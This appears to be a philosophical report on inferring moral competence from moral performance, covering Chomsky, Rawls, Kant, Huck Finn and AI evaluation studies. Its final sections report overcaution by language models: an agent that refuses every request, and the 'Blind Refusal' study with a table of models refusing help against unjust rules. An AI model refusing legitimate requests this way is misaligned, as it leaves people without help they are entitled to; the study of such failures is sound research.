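# Inferring moral competence from moral performance, and what systematic failure shows

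## Moral performance and moral competence

Moral performance is what a person or machine says or does in morally significant cases, and how appropriate it is. Moral competence is the capacity to judge or act appropriately because of the morally relevant features of a case, meaning the facts that bear on what ought to be done, such as that someone will be harmed. Observers can't see competence directly, so they have to infer it from performance. Philosophers, psychologists and, lately, computer scientists disagree about when that inference is sound.

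A nurse has worked on one hospital ward for ten years and has always treated patients fairly. When two people need pain relief at once, she goes first to the one in more pain, even if the other is charming or related to a hospital board member. When her colleagues call her fair, they mean not only that she has treated the right patients first, but also that she notices pain and gives it due weight. They would expect her to do the same on a ward she had never seen.

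The record fits that description, but it also fits others. Suppose a senior colleague ranks patients by need on a whiteboard every morning, and the nurse simply follows that order on her rounds. Her ten years of fair treatment would look the same until a morning when the whiteboard was wrong. Or suppose that, sixteen hours into a double shift, she leaves a call bell ringing for an hour. Few people would conclude that she had never cared about pain. If she turned out to be slow whenever a patient spoke little English, that conclusion would be harder to resist, though someone might still reply that she can't understand what those patients are telling her.

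### Knowing a language and using it

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of the language on particular occasions. Ordinary talk is full of false starts and sentences that change plan halfway, and nobody takes a false start as evidence that the speaker doesn't know English. Chomsky therefore described an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction, shifts of attention, or errors in applying that knowledge. He adds that these errors may be "random or characteristic", so an error that occurs in the same place every time can still belong to performance.

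One of Chomsky's examples describes "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" as a friend of the speaker. Most readers lose the thread, although the facts are simple: some students recognised a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is a friend. The rule for building relative clauses isn't the problem, since nobody has trouble with "the boy who the students recognized". The order makes the sentence difficult, because a reader has to hold the man, the boy and the students in mind before reaching any verb, and then match three verbs to them in reverse. A sentence about a cat that caught a rat that stole some cheese also attaches one relative clause to another, but each verb directly follows its subject. According to Chomsky, a listener with a limited memory could in principle follow a chain of that kind at any length, whereas nesting soon exceeds what the memory can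 hold.

Chomsky therefore treats acceptability and grammaticality as separate scales. A sentence is acceptable if it sounds natural and listeners understand it immediately, without pencil and paper, and grammatical if the rules of the language assign it an interpretation. The nested sentence is low on acceptability but high on grammaticality. He argues that the grammar cannot explain the low acceptability, because no particular rule could exclude such sentences. Limiting how often a rule may apply would miss sentences that are just as confusing because several different rules each apply once.

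Finite memory may not be the only cause. A relative clause inside another relative clause seems to be harder than other kinds of nesting, and Chomsky guesses that the mind has one procedure for each kind of phrase and has trouble starting a procedure while it is still running the same one. On either explanation, an interfering condition stops an existing competence from showing. Either explanation also predicts that the failure should go away once the burden on memory does, and it does go away when people have a pencil and a minute to bracket the clauses.

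Chomsky held that most of the rules of a language lie far beyond its speakers' awareness and that their reports about their own competence may be wrong. The linguist, like the child learning the language, therefore has to infer the underlying system from performance rather than rely on what speakers say they know.

### The comparison with grammar in moral theory

Rawls (1999) made a similar proposal about morality in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He assumed that people normally acquire a sense of justice, a skill in judging things to be just or unjust and in giving reasons for those judgements. He held that describing this skill requires a set of principles that, together with a person's beliefs about the circumstances, leads to the judgements the person makes, and not just a list of those judgements. Rawls compared this with describing a native speaker's sense of which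 sentences are well formed, and cited the opening pages of Chomsky's book. Since a grammar needs theory that goes far beyond the rules of thumb speakers can recite, he saw no reason to expect everyday moral maxims to capture the sense of justice.

Rawls also needed a counterpart to memory limits, and he used his notion of "considered judgments" for this. He sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He thinks moral capacities are most likely to show themselves without distortion in the judgements that remain. This rule would probably exclude the nurse's sixteenth hour. The obvious worry is that someone who admires her can always excuse a failure afterwards by saying she was tired. Rawls replies that the criteria are not arbitrary, because they resemble the ones that pick out careful judgements on any subject. That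 helps, since one can check how long a shift lasted without first deciding whether the nurse did wrong.

The legal scholar John Mikhail turned the comparison into a research programme. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) poses five main questions about moral cognition, each with a direct parallel in linguistics, and borrows the distinction between competence and performance to interpret them. The data are people's verdicts on chosen cases, including the trolley problems. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, it will kill the five unless someone pushes a man into its path. Most people accept the diversion and reject the push, and many cannot say why. Mikhail explains a large class of such verdicts by supposing that people tacitly know two legal rules. The first prohibits intentional battery,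 roughly harmful contact with someone who has not agreed to it. The second, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a harmful side effect if the harm is neither the aim nor the means and the good is great enough. Pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting the trolley. Mikhail considered none of the evidence conclusive, but judged that together it gave "at least modest support" to the idea of an innate moral faculty resembling the language faculty.

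Others doubted the comparison. In a critical appraisal published in the same journal later in 2007, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argued that the formal concepts of grammar are of limited value for studying moral judgement, its development or its diversity. *Moral Nativism* (2017) found little evidence that moral judgements follow the principles and parameters model, in which all languages share a fixed set of principles but differ in how they set a few parameters. It did, however, take the ease with which people learn moral rules as a sign that the human brain is somehow prepared for them.

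Linguistics and ethics also differ in what makes a judgement correct. In linguistics the standard is the tacit knowledge of native speakers, and Chomsky insists that any test of grammaticality must be judged against it. A construction that all speakers of a dialect accept is grammatical in that dialect, but slavery does not become acceptable because all members of a community sincerely accept it. Rawls partly allows for this difference. He notes that people may revise their judgements to fit an attractive account of their own sense of justice, and he wants a theory to match the judgements they hold after such reflection.

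These objections count against the idea of an innate moral rulebook, and against equating moral competence with whatever a person's moral psychology contains. They do not affect the analogy's more modest claim that a person's performance on a given occasion may not reflect their capacity, which is also true of chess and cooking.

### The current definition

Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities gave the two terms their current form in a 2026 paper in *Nature* on how to test AI systems for moral competence. They start from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, explained the definition to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Moral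 performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations". An agent can therefore, in May's words, "perform well but not understand".

Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The party is a morally relevant feature, whereas the day of the week is not. A competent agent's verdict should therefore change when the party is added to the case, but not when the weekday changes.

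Papers word the definition of moral competence differently, and the wording affects what counts as competence. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as producing outputs in response to relevant moral considerations, which requires a connection between some feature of the case and the answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes it as a capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. This may require more, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without having a reason for ringing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) had earlier defined it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. On a literal reading, the nurse who copies the whiteboard has that ability for as long as the whiteboard is right. Freire and colleagues describe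 a more demanding sense of the term, which applies only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and they think current AI systems lack competence in that sense.

Philosophers disagree about how much moral competence requires. The definition by Haas and colleagues takes a middle position. It excludes the nurse who copies the whiteboard, because need plays no part in how she chooses, but it does not make competence depend on what an agent feels or whether it can bear blame.

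The definition came out of work on language models. A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict a probable next word or piece of a word, and it writes answers by making these predictions one after another. Language models have revived the old question because their moral answers are often as good as a thoughtful person's, even though, as Wasson and colleagues observe, the training objective does not require the program to weigh the values at stake.

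In recent studies that May described to UAB Reporter, many members of the public preferred an AI's moral reasoning to that of people, including the reasoning in the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence, but researchers have not agreed on whether the models have it. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that recent papers have overstated the evidence against the models. In their view, training on internet-scale text, and then on instructions and human feedback, was enough to produce at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning.

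The training objective neither requires a program to weigh values nor prevents it from doing so. A program might predict a careful moral writer better if it kept track of the same things the writer did.

### Two inferences and a measure of evidence

The inference from success is that an agent that reliably judges and acts well in morally significant cases has a capacity that responds to morally relevant features. The inference from failure is that an agent lacks this capacity if its moral judgements or actions go wrong in the same way whenever some identifiable feature is present.

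Neither inference is deductive. The whiteboard could produce the nurse's record without the capacity, and people who know English well still stumble over nested sentences every time. The evidence can still support the conclusion, and the usual measure of how strongly it does so is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true.

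Suppose a woman wakes up, wonders whether it rained in the night, and sees that her lawn is wet. The lawn is wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights, but dew and the sprinkler also leave it wet after 45 per cent of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.45 = 2. A wet street would be much stronger evidence, because the street is wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights but only 3 per cent of dry ones, which gives a ratio of 30. Rain makes a wet lawn and a wet street equally probable, so the street is better evidence only because it is so seldom wet without rain.

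The ratio tells her how far to change her mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If she first put the odds of rain at 1 to 4 (20 per cent), the wet lawn alone raises them to 2 to 4 (about 33 per cent), and the wet street alone raises them to 30 to 4 (about 88 per cent). The same calculation works for evidence against rain. A dry street has a probability of 0.10 after a rainy night and 0.97 after a dry one, a ratio of about 0.1, so it lowers the original odds to about 1 to 39. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would not change the odds.

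If the nurse responds to her patients' pain, a fair record over ten years is very probable, so the numerator of the fraction is high. The denominator is also high, because she would very probably have the same record without responding to their pain on a ward where the whiteboard is always right.

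## Doing the right thing and responding to the reasons for it

Whether ten fair years on the ward count as evidence of the nurse's moral competence depends partly on what competence is. If it is only consistently treating patients fairly, she has it, and the whiteboard makes no difference. If it requires her choices to depend on the patients' pain, she may lack it. If it also requires understanding why patients in more pain should go first, even a nurse who always goes straight to the patient in the most pain might lack it.

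Three accounts of moral competence differ in what they require. On the behavioural account, competence is reliable conformity to moral standards. The sensitivity account also requires that this conformity depend on the morally relevant features of the case, so that changing those features tends to change the response. The understanding account further requires that the agent grasp why those features matter. Depending on the account, good behaviour is therefore evidence that the agent will behave well in similar cases, that its responses depend on the morally relevant features, or that it understands why those features matter.

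Writers on the subject don't always say which account they hold. Kilov and colleagues, for instance, define competence in terms of conformity to moral principles, which sounds behavioural. But they also criticise earlier evaluations of language models for focusing on verdicts and neglecting the reasoning behind them, which suggests they want more than conformity. Philosophers have argued about the same choice for much longer, usually while asking when a right action deserves praise. Two of their standard cases are a shopkeeper and a boy on a raft.

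### Kant's shopkeeper

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), describes a tradesman who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. Kant doesn't think this honest service is enough to show that the man acts from duty or from principles of honesty, because in a busy market his own advantage requires it. Kant also sees no reason to suppose that he charges fairly out of love for his customers.

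On the behavioural account, the shopkeeper is competent at pricing for as long as honesty is profitable. On the sensitivity account, his competence depends on whether he would overcharge a child if nobody would ever find out, which Kant doesn't say. If he would, the child's inexperience affects his prices only through his reputation, and he lacks the capacity to respond to fairness. But he might not, and a man can set fair prices for profit in ordinary cases while still being able to respond to fairness when profit doesn't settle what to charge. Kant was asking about the motive behind an action, whereas competence is a capacity, which people can have without using.

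Barbara Herman thinks the profit motive produces right actions only by luck, according to *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), Pomona College's course notes on her 1981 article about the motive of duty. The shopkeeper would turn to shady dealing if he could get away with it. She finds the same fault in sympathy. A sympathetic man who sees someone struggling with a heavy box will want to help even if the box is full of art stolen from a museum. Herman concludes that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from an interest in its being right, so that its rightness is the "nonaccidental effect of the agent's concern".

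The example of the art thieves is also open to doubt. A sympathetic man may well feel for the thieves' victims too, and people who want above all to do their duty also go wrong, for instance by sending so much famine aid that it ruins farmers in the country they meant to help. Moral competence requires at least some knowledge of what the right thing is, which is different from wanting to do it.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), doubts that the shopkeeper's real problem is unreliability. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. His fair prices would still seem accidental to her, because his reason for charging them isn't what makes them right. In the same way, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a superior novel by accident.

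In Arpaly's imagined world, a shopkeeper who cared about fairness and one who cared about profit would always charge the same price, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 however long anyone watched. They would differ only in what they would do if the invisible hand failed. A defender of the behavioural account can reply that if it never fails, the customers have nothing to complain about, and that seems right as far as the customers go. But in actual markets it can fail, which is why self-interest is such a common rival explanation of honest trading.

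### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Like everyone he knows, Huck thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, who in Jim's case is Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and resolves to turn him in. When the opportunity comes, he can't do it. He blames weakness of will and decides that he might as well stay a bad boy.

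Arpaly compares two readings of the episode. On the first, which she attributes to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Huck is simply soft-hearted and can't bear to see a man in chains. That would make him a racist boy who does something good by accident. On the second, Huck's time with Jim has shown him that Jim is a person much like himself, with the same language and superstitions, although Huck never thinks this through. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. On this reading, his reluctance to betray Jim comes largely from having perceived him as a person, and Jim's being a person is morally relevant if anything is. Huck doesn't believe, even at the back of his mind, that he is doing right, and Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

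If she is right, an interest in the rightness of one's action, which Herman requires, isn't necessary for moral worth. Arpaly argues that it isn't sufficient either. She describes Ron, a Jewish extremist who thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He badly wants Tamara dead, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish and he is trying to do what is right. He acts correctly and from a conscientious motive, but his restraint depends on Tamara's ethnicity, which is morally irrelevant. On Arpaly's account, a person deserves praise for a right action if she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she recognises them as moral reasons.

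Huck is a hard case for the behavioural account because what he says conflicts with what he does. He would say it is wrong to help a runaway slave, and then he would help one. On the sensitivity account, the verdict depends on why he helps, and the two readings of his motive predict different behaviour. If he helps because he can't bear the sight of chains, he would feel the same pull towards a justly imprisoned murderer, and perhaps very little towards a slave whose bondage left no visible mark. If he is responding to Jim's being a person, he would tell those cases apart. Even then, he might respond this way only to someone he had lived beside on a raft, in which case his competence would be real but narrow. On the understanding account, he fails on either reading, because he can't say what is wrong with handing Jim over and thinks he ought to do it.

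### What sensitivity requires and what understanding adds

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives the best-known statement of the sensitivity view. McDowell says that one can rely on a kind person to behave kindly when the situation calls for it. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs by blind instinct, the kind person is aware of what the situation requires and acts for that reason. He describes kindness as a "reliable sensitivity" to a certain sort of requirement, something like a capacity for perception. An action doesn't count as kindness if the agent needed an extra incentive, such as a good reputation, so this view excludes the shopkeeper.

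For McDowell, a kind person need not be articulate or even have the concept of kindness, as long as she thinks of what she does as "the thing to do". This requirement is weaker than the understanding account's but stronger than Arpaly's, which Huck meets even though he thinks the thing to do is to turn Jim in. The sensitivity account as defined here is closer to Arpaly's view on this point, since its test is whether a response depends on the relevant feature, not how the agent would describe it.

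Sensitivity to one kind of reason is rarely enough for acting rightly. McDowell points out that being gentle with someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, because someone else has a right that matters more. A teacher who raises a pupil's mark because the pupil is crying has responded to a morally relevant feature but has been unfair to the rest of the class. So a kind person must also be able to tell when fairness should decide. McDowell argues more generally that nobody fully possesses one virtue without possessing them all. That seems too strong for actual people, who are often patient but not brave. But the teacher example shows that someone could respond perfectly to distress and still judge badly when distress is only one consideration.

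McDowell also doubts that anyone could write the competence down as a set of rules. However carefully a person drew up such a code, she would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. He connects this with Wittgenstein's example of a man who has learned to add 2, continues the series correctly as far as 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008. McDowell is attacking a picture of understanding as a kind of inner clockwork that produces the right next step, but the example also limits what an observer can claim, because any finite record of correct answers is compatible with a later departure from the rule.

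Kant had drawn a similar conclusion about motives. He thought experience could never establish with complete certainty that even one action was done purely from duty, since a hidden impulse of self-love might lie behind the greatest sacrifice, and people can't fully rule this out in their own case. On these arguments, a good record can't prove competence, but it can still make competence more probable.

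Alison Hills has worked out in detail what it would take to understand a moral matter as well as know about it. Suppose a mother tells her son that it would be wrong to read his sister's diary. He can know that it is wrong by trusting her, without having much idea why. To understand why, on Hills's account, he would need several related abilities:

- to follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
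- to give an explanation in his own words
- to draw the verdict from the reason, concluding from the fact that the diary is private that he shouldn't read it
- to do the same in a similar case, such as a phone she has left unlocked
- to supply the right reason when he starts from the verdict, both for the diary and for the phone

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), a survey of the debate, discusses a possible explanation for why people find it odd to settle moral questions by taking someone's word for the answer. On this view, people ought to acquire moral understanding and use it to make up their own minds.

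The third and fourth abilities are close to what the sensitivity account requires, since a boy who has them will change his verdict when the relevant facts change. The understanding account goes further mainly by requiring explanations. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the list is too narrow. On her view, moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and Hills can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A woman who has lost a parent may understand what she owes a grieving friend better than someone who could give the same explanation from a book. Sliwa's proposal doesn't require explanations, but Huck would still fail it because he gets the verdict wrong.

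### Recognising a reason and acting on it

A person can see what she ought to do and not do it. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza allow for this in their theory of moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter from a 1998 book, they hold that someone is responsible for an action only if it comes from a process of their own, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons. It is difficult to say how responsive the process has to be.

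If moral responsibility required an agent's decision-making to lead to the right action whenever there was sufficient reason for it, people who give in to temptation would never be responsible for doing so. A weaker condition, requiring only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a reason and acts on it, would be too easy to meet. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who meets the weaker condition, although most people would hesitate to hold him responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. A driver who saw a £50 fine as a reason not to speed, but not a £500 fine, would show this kind of pattern.

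They solve this by separating receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to turn that recognition into choice and action. They require enough receptivity for the reasons an agent recognises to form an intelligible pattern, but only a little reactivity. This suits a theory of blame, because a thief who knows he shouldn't steal can properly be blamed. It would be a poor standard for competence in action, because a nurse who recognised every patient's need but acted on it only once a year would meet the condition for reactivity.

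In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Seth Lazar draws a parallel distinction for AI systems. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Its analytical part is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. Its practical part is being disposed to take those actions.

Arpaly gives an example of analytical competence without practical competence. Mary realises that if she doesn't return a friend's book promptly, she will break a promise and cause unnecessary distress. She feels guilty, but it is freezing outside and she wants to finish her novel before her birthday, so she doesn't go to the post office. Mary would do well on a written test about promises.

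The reverse case is a student who preaches the selfishness of *Atlas Shrugged* but loses sleep helping other students with their work. His theory of what he has reason to do is terrible, but he notices when people need help and provides it. Lazar allows for people like this, who understand reasons badly but are intuitively disposed to do the right thing. Fischer and Ravizza's terms fit the student less neatly, because reactivity means acting on reasons one has recognised. They could say that he does recognise the other students' need as a reason to help, even though his stated theory denies it. Huck would be receptive to reasons in the same way.

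McDowell, following Aristotle, would say that Mary, like anyone who fails to act well, doesn't see the situation quite as a virtuous person would, because a desire to do something else has clouded her view of it. On his account, a virtuous person in her place wouldn't weigh the cold against the promise, since the promise would silence the cold as a reason for staying in. Arpaly thinks that Mary sees everything relevant and just doesn't care enough, although she admits that the two failings are hard to tell apart. She notes that many people have wondered whether a spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't mind it. Often it is a bit of both, because people who care little about something tend not to notice it.

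Most of the evidence on language models concerns the analytical half of moral competence. Lazar now thinks the best models probably reason about moral questions better than the median human, but he acknowledges that his group has mostly tested whether they can recognise and understand reasons. He describes the hope that this will also improve their conduct as a bet. He observes that people who want to become more ethical don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do it.

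### The case for judging by behaviour

Matthew Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* (2025) is the best recent defence of the behavioural account. Brophy assumes that language models used in morally sensitive roles have no moral understanding, but he proposes to call them morally competent if they behave reliably enough. His ten criteria include moral concordance, which means that a system's outputs stay within the range of defensible human responses, and corrigibility, which means that people can correct the system when it goes wrong. Others cover resistance to manipulation and willingness to acknowledge reasonable disagreement.

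Brophy argues that the older standards suited earlier machines. MedEthEx, a 2007 program for medical ethics, applied explicit principles, so a reader could trace the steps behind each recommendation. A language model spreads its processing over billions of parameters, and Brophy considers it a category error to look there for reasons like those of a human mind. Companies and public bodies already use such systems. If regulators insisted on genuine comprehension, they would have to rule out most advanced AI, however well it behaved.

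Brophy expects critics to call this moral fakery and to compare the machine to an actor playing a virtuous person. He accepts the comparison, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He also argues that the critics idealise human beings. Research in moral psychology suggests that people often reach a verdict by intuition and construct the justification afterwards, so a machine that does the same isn't obviously different in kind. He thinks safe and fair behaviour matters more in a hospital or on a road than what produces it.

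Much of this is persuasive. A patient whose place in the queue depends on a program has good reason to care more about how it will treat her than about whether it understands fairness. The weak point is the word "reliably" in Brophy's reply about the actor. An actor with a script behaves like a virtuous person as long as the script lasts. If an audience member collapses, the actor has to notice what a virtuous person would notice, without help from the script.

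Brophy seems to see this, because his criteria require more than conformity. He wants systems to respond to morally relevant factors, and his criterion of context sensitivity includes picking those factors out from the rest of a situation. He also says that a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck for helping Jim, but he hopes that a morally sophisticated system would reject the norms in its training data and endorse the escape. A system that merely conformed to the standards it had learned couldn't do that. Brophy doesn't require consciousness or understanding, and neither does the sensitivity account. So the behavioural account, at its strongest, is very similar to the sensitivity account.

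### The account on which the inference is worth making

From here on, this report uses "moral competence" in the sensitivity account's sense, which is also how Haas and colleagues define it in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. The report adopts this sense because, under the other two accounts, an inference from good behaviour to moral competence would have to establish either too little or too much. The choice doesn't settle what deserves praise or whether understanding is valuable.

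The behavioural account treats moral competence as good behaviour itself, so inferring competence from performance only requires checking that the observed cases were numerous and varied enough. Competence in this sense also can't explain the behaviour. Haas and her co-authors wrote, in a passage that UAB Reporter quotes, that proof of a model's moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that it will perform reliably at scale. If competence were reliable performance, that would amount to saying that reliable performance is good evidence of itself.

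The understanding account has the opposite problem. Suppose a traveller who is leaving town for good overpays a shopkeeper without noticing, and he runs after her with the money. A shopkeeper who could explain why he owed it to her and one who simply felt that he had to give it back would be equally likely to do this, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. Hills's abilities can be tested by asking for explanations, but the speaker may have made up a fluent explanation afterwards. If competence also requires motivation and concern for others, as in the strong sense that Freire and colleagues describe, it can't be inferred from performance. On their view, even successful answers from a language model don't show that it has the required capacities.

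The same incident is also evidence about sensitivity to fairness. Suppose that a shopkeeper who responds to fairness would return the money in 90 per cent of such cases, and that one who cares only about profit would do so in 15 per cent, perhaps because he worries that someone is watching. Returning the money then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. An observer who began with even odds should put them at 6 to 1 in favour of sensitivity, a probability of about 86 per cent. Years of honest prices in a busy market might not have changed her odds at all.

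The account has its own difficulties. To apply it, an observer must already have a view about which features are morally relevant, and a sincere person can get that badly wrong, as Ron does. Sensitivity also comes in degrees and can be limited to certain people or places, as Huck's may be. And Mary and the *Atlas Shrugged* student are both sensitive to other people's needs, Mary in her judgements and the student in his conduct, so anyone who calls an agent competent has to say whether they mean competent at judging or at acting.

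## What makes moral performance reliable

The inference from success begins with an agent that reliably judges and acts well, and the usual evidence of reliability is a success rate. Suppose the nurse's manager reviews 1,000 of her decisions about whom to help first and finds that she got 98 per cent right. In 950 of them, nobody had any reason to favour the patient in less pain. In the other 50, that patient was charming or well connected. If she made ten mistakes in each group, she was right in about 99 per cent of the easy decisions and 80 per cent of the hard ones.

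The manager could truthfully report any of the three figures. Each is a rate over a particular set of cases, which statisticians call a reference class, and we learn little from a claim that someone is reliable until we know which class the speaker means.

### How the choice of cases affects the rate

Classes can differ in difficulty. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models 687 clear moral questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian on the road, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. A test with only clear questions would have given most of these models excellent marks without showing anything about how they handle ambiguous ones.

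A hundred cases can also be so similar that they provide little more evidence than one. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of moral questions wrong. Its chance of a perfect score on a test of 20 unrelated questions is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the 20 questions are really two questions with the names and places changed, and the agent answers every version of a question alike, its chance is 0.9², or 81 per cent. A perfect score on the varied test would therefore be fairly good evidence of a low error rate, but on the repetitive test it would be very weak evidence.

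*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews tests ranging from eight short cases in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. The larger set provides far more evidence about how a model judges trolley problems, but the eight cases may be a better guide to how it would treat a patient's secrets. Passing several different tests doesn't always make the evidence stronger either, because new datasets build on old ones and can carry over their shortcomings, according to the survey *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026).

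### Skill, shape and situation

A success rate describes what an agent did, whereas reliability also concerns what it would do. Ernest Sosa, in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), defines a competence as a disposition to succeed with a certain aim, and he divides it into skill, shape and situation. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, explain the division with an archer. His skill is what he acquired in years of practice. His shape is his own condition at the time, such as whether he is sober. The situation is everything outside him that affects the shot, such as the wind. A competence is complete when all three are in order. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, also explains this, but calls the skill the "seat".

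Buhr et al. prefer to say that a drunk archer who misses still has his skill, rather than that he has lost it for the evening, because he only needs to sober up to shoot well again, while learning to shoot took him years. The same reasoning applies to a nurse who left a call bell unanswered in the sixteenth hour of her shift. If a night's sleep restores her usual attentiveness, the problem was her shape, meaning her temporary condition. If she is slow with patients who speak little English, and an interpreter removes the delay, the problem was the situation.

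A competence is a disposition to succeed over a range of normal conditions, so a competent archer may still miss in a gale. On Sosa's view, the norms of the activity help determine which conditions count as normal. The range should be wide for moral competence, because people often have to make moral decisions when they are tired, hurried or annoyed. A nurse who is fair only after a good night's sleep lacks much of what an emergency ward needs from her, even if her underlying skill is intact. The required success rate also varies by activity, since an archer who hits the bull's-eye half the time may be very good, while a nurse has to treat far more than half her patients fairly.

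The range of situations someone can handle matters as well as their success rate. In the interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (Marshall, 2016), Sosa imagines an archer who shoots only when the target is a foot away. The archer would hardly ever miss, but Sosa calls this "an unimpressive competence". He also compares a competition archer, who must shoot when his turn comes, with a hunter, who can choose her shots. Part of the hunter's competence is holding back when she would probably miss, but if she holds back too often, her competence covers a narrower range of shots. A moral adviser could similarly get a nearly perfect record by answering only the easy questions and calling the rest personal decisions. Interpreting its record requires knowing how many questions it declined and whether it could have answered them well.

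### Invariance and discrimination

Even over a wide range of cases, the number of right answers may not show how an agent reaches them. Reliable moral performance requires invariance, which is giving the same response when only morally irrelevant features change, and discrimination, which is giving a different response when a change in a morally relevant feature alters what is right. For example, someone judging a lie told to a spouse should reach the same verdict whatever the day of the week, but a different one if the lie conceals a planned surprise party.

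Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, of which 80 deserve refusal and 20 deserve help, and it refuses them all. It scores 80 per cent. It is also invariant, since no change in the wording or in who is asking would alter its answer. But it refuses 100 per cent of both kinds of request, so it does not distinguish between them. If 20 requests had deserved refusal and 80 had deserved help, the same behaviour would have scored 20 per cent.

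A more discerning agent might refuse 64 of the 80 bad requests and 4 of the 20 good ones. It also scores 80 per cent (64 + 16 correct decisions out of 100), but it refuses 80 per cent of the bad requests and only 20 per cent of the good ones, so its refusals are evidence that a request is bad. The odds that a request chosen at random is bad are 4 to 1. A refusal by the discerning agent has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which raises those odds to 16 to 1. A refusal by the agent that refuses everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

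Discrimination isn't enough by itself either. A teacher who gives lower marks to copied essays than to honest ones is responding to something relevant, but if she also takes marks off for ugly handwriting, some honest pupils will get lower marks than cheats with neat handwriting.

### A test with unjust rules

Some actual language models come close to the agent that refuses everything. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the models distinguish rules that deserve compliance from rules that don't. Its 1,290 cases are requests for help in getting around a rule. In the control cases the rule is just and properly applied, like a speed limit near a school. In the others the rule doesn't deserve compliance, because the authority has no right to make it, its content is unjust or absurd, officials apply it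 unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. One user's landlord, for example, wants his tenants to log a Somali family's visitors.

A language model wrote the cases, and automated checks removed those in which the injustice was debatable or the user wanted something, such as a forged document, that a model could refuse on other grounds. The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families on the remaining cases. Another model then classified each response by whether it gave the user workable advice for getting around the rule. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with almost all.

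On average, the models helped with 24.6 per cent of the requests about defeated rules and 4.2 per cent of those about just rules. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Helped with just rules | Helped with defeated rules | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini-base | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.8% | 39.3% | 35.5 |
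| Grok-4-fast | 5.3% | 41.1% | 35.8 |
| Grok-4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 24.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini-base refused 99.5 per cent of the requests about just rules and 92.3 per cent of those about defeated rules, so a refusal from it has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08. A test without defeated rules would have made it look almost perfect. Grok-4 helped far more often, but it also helped with a third of the requests it should have refused.

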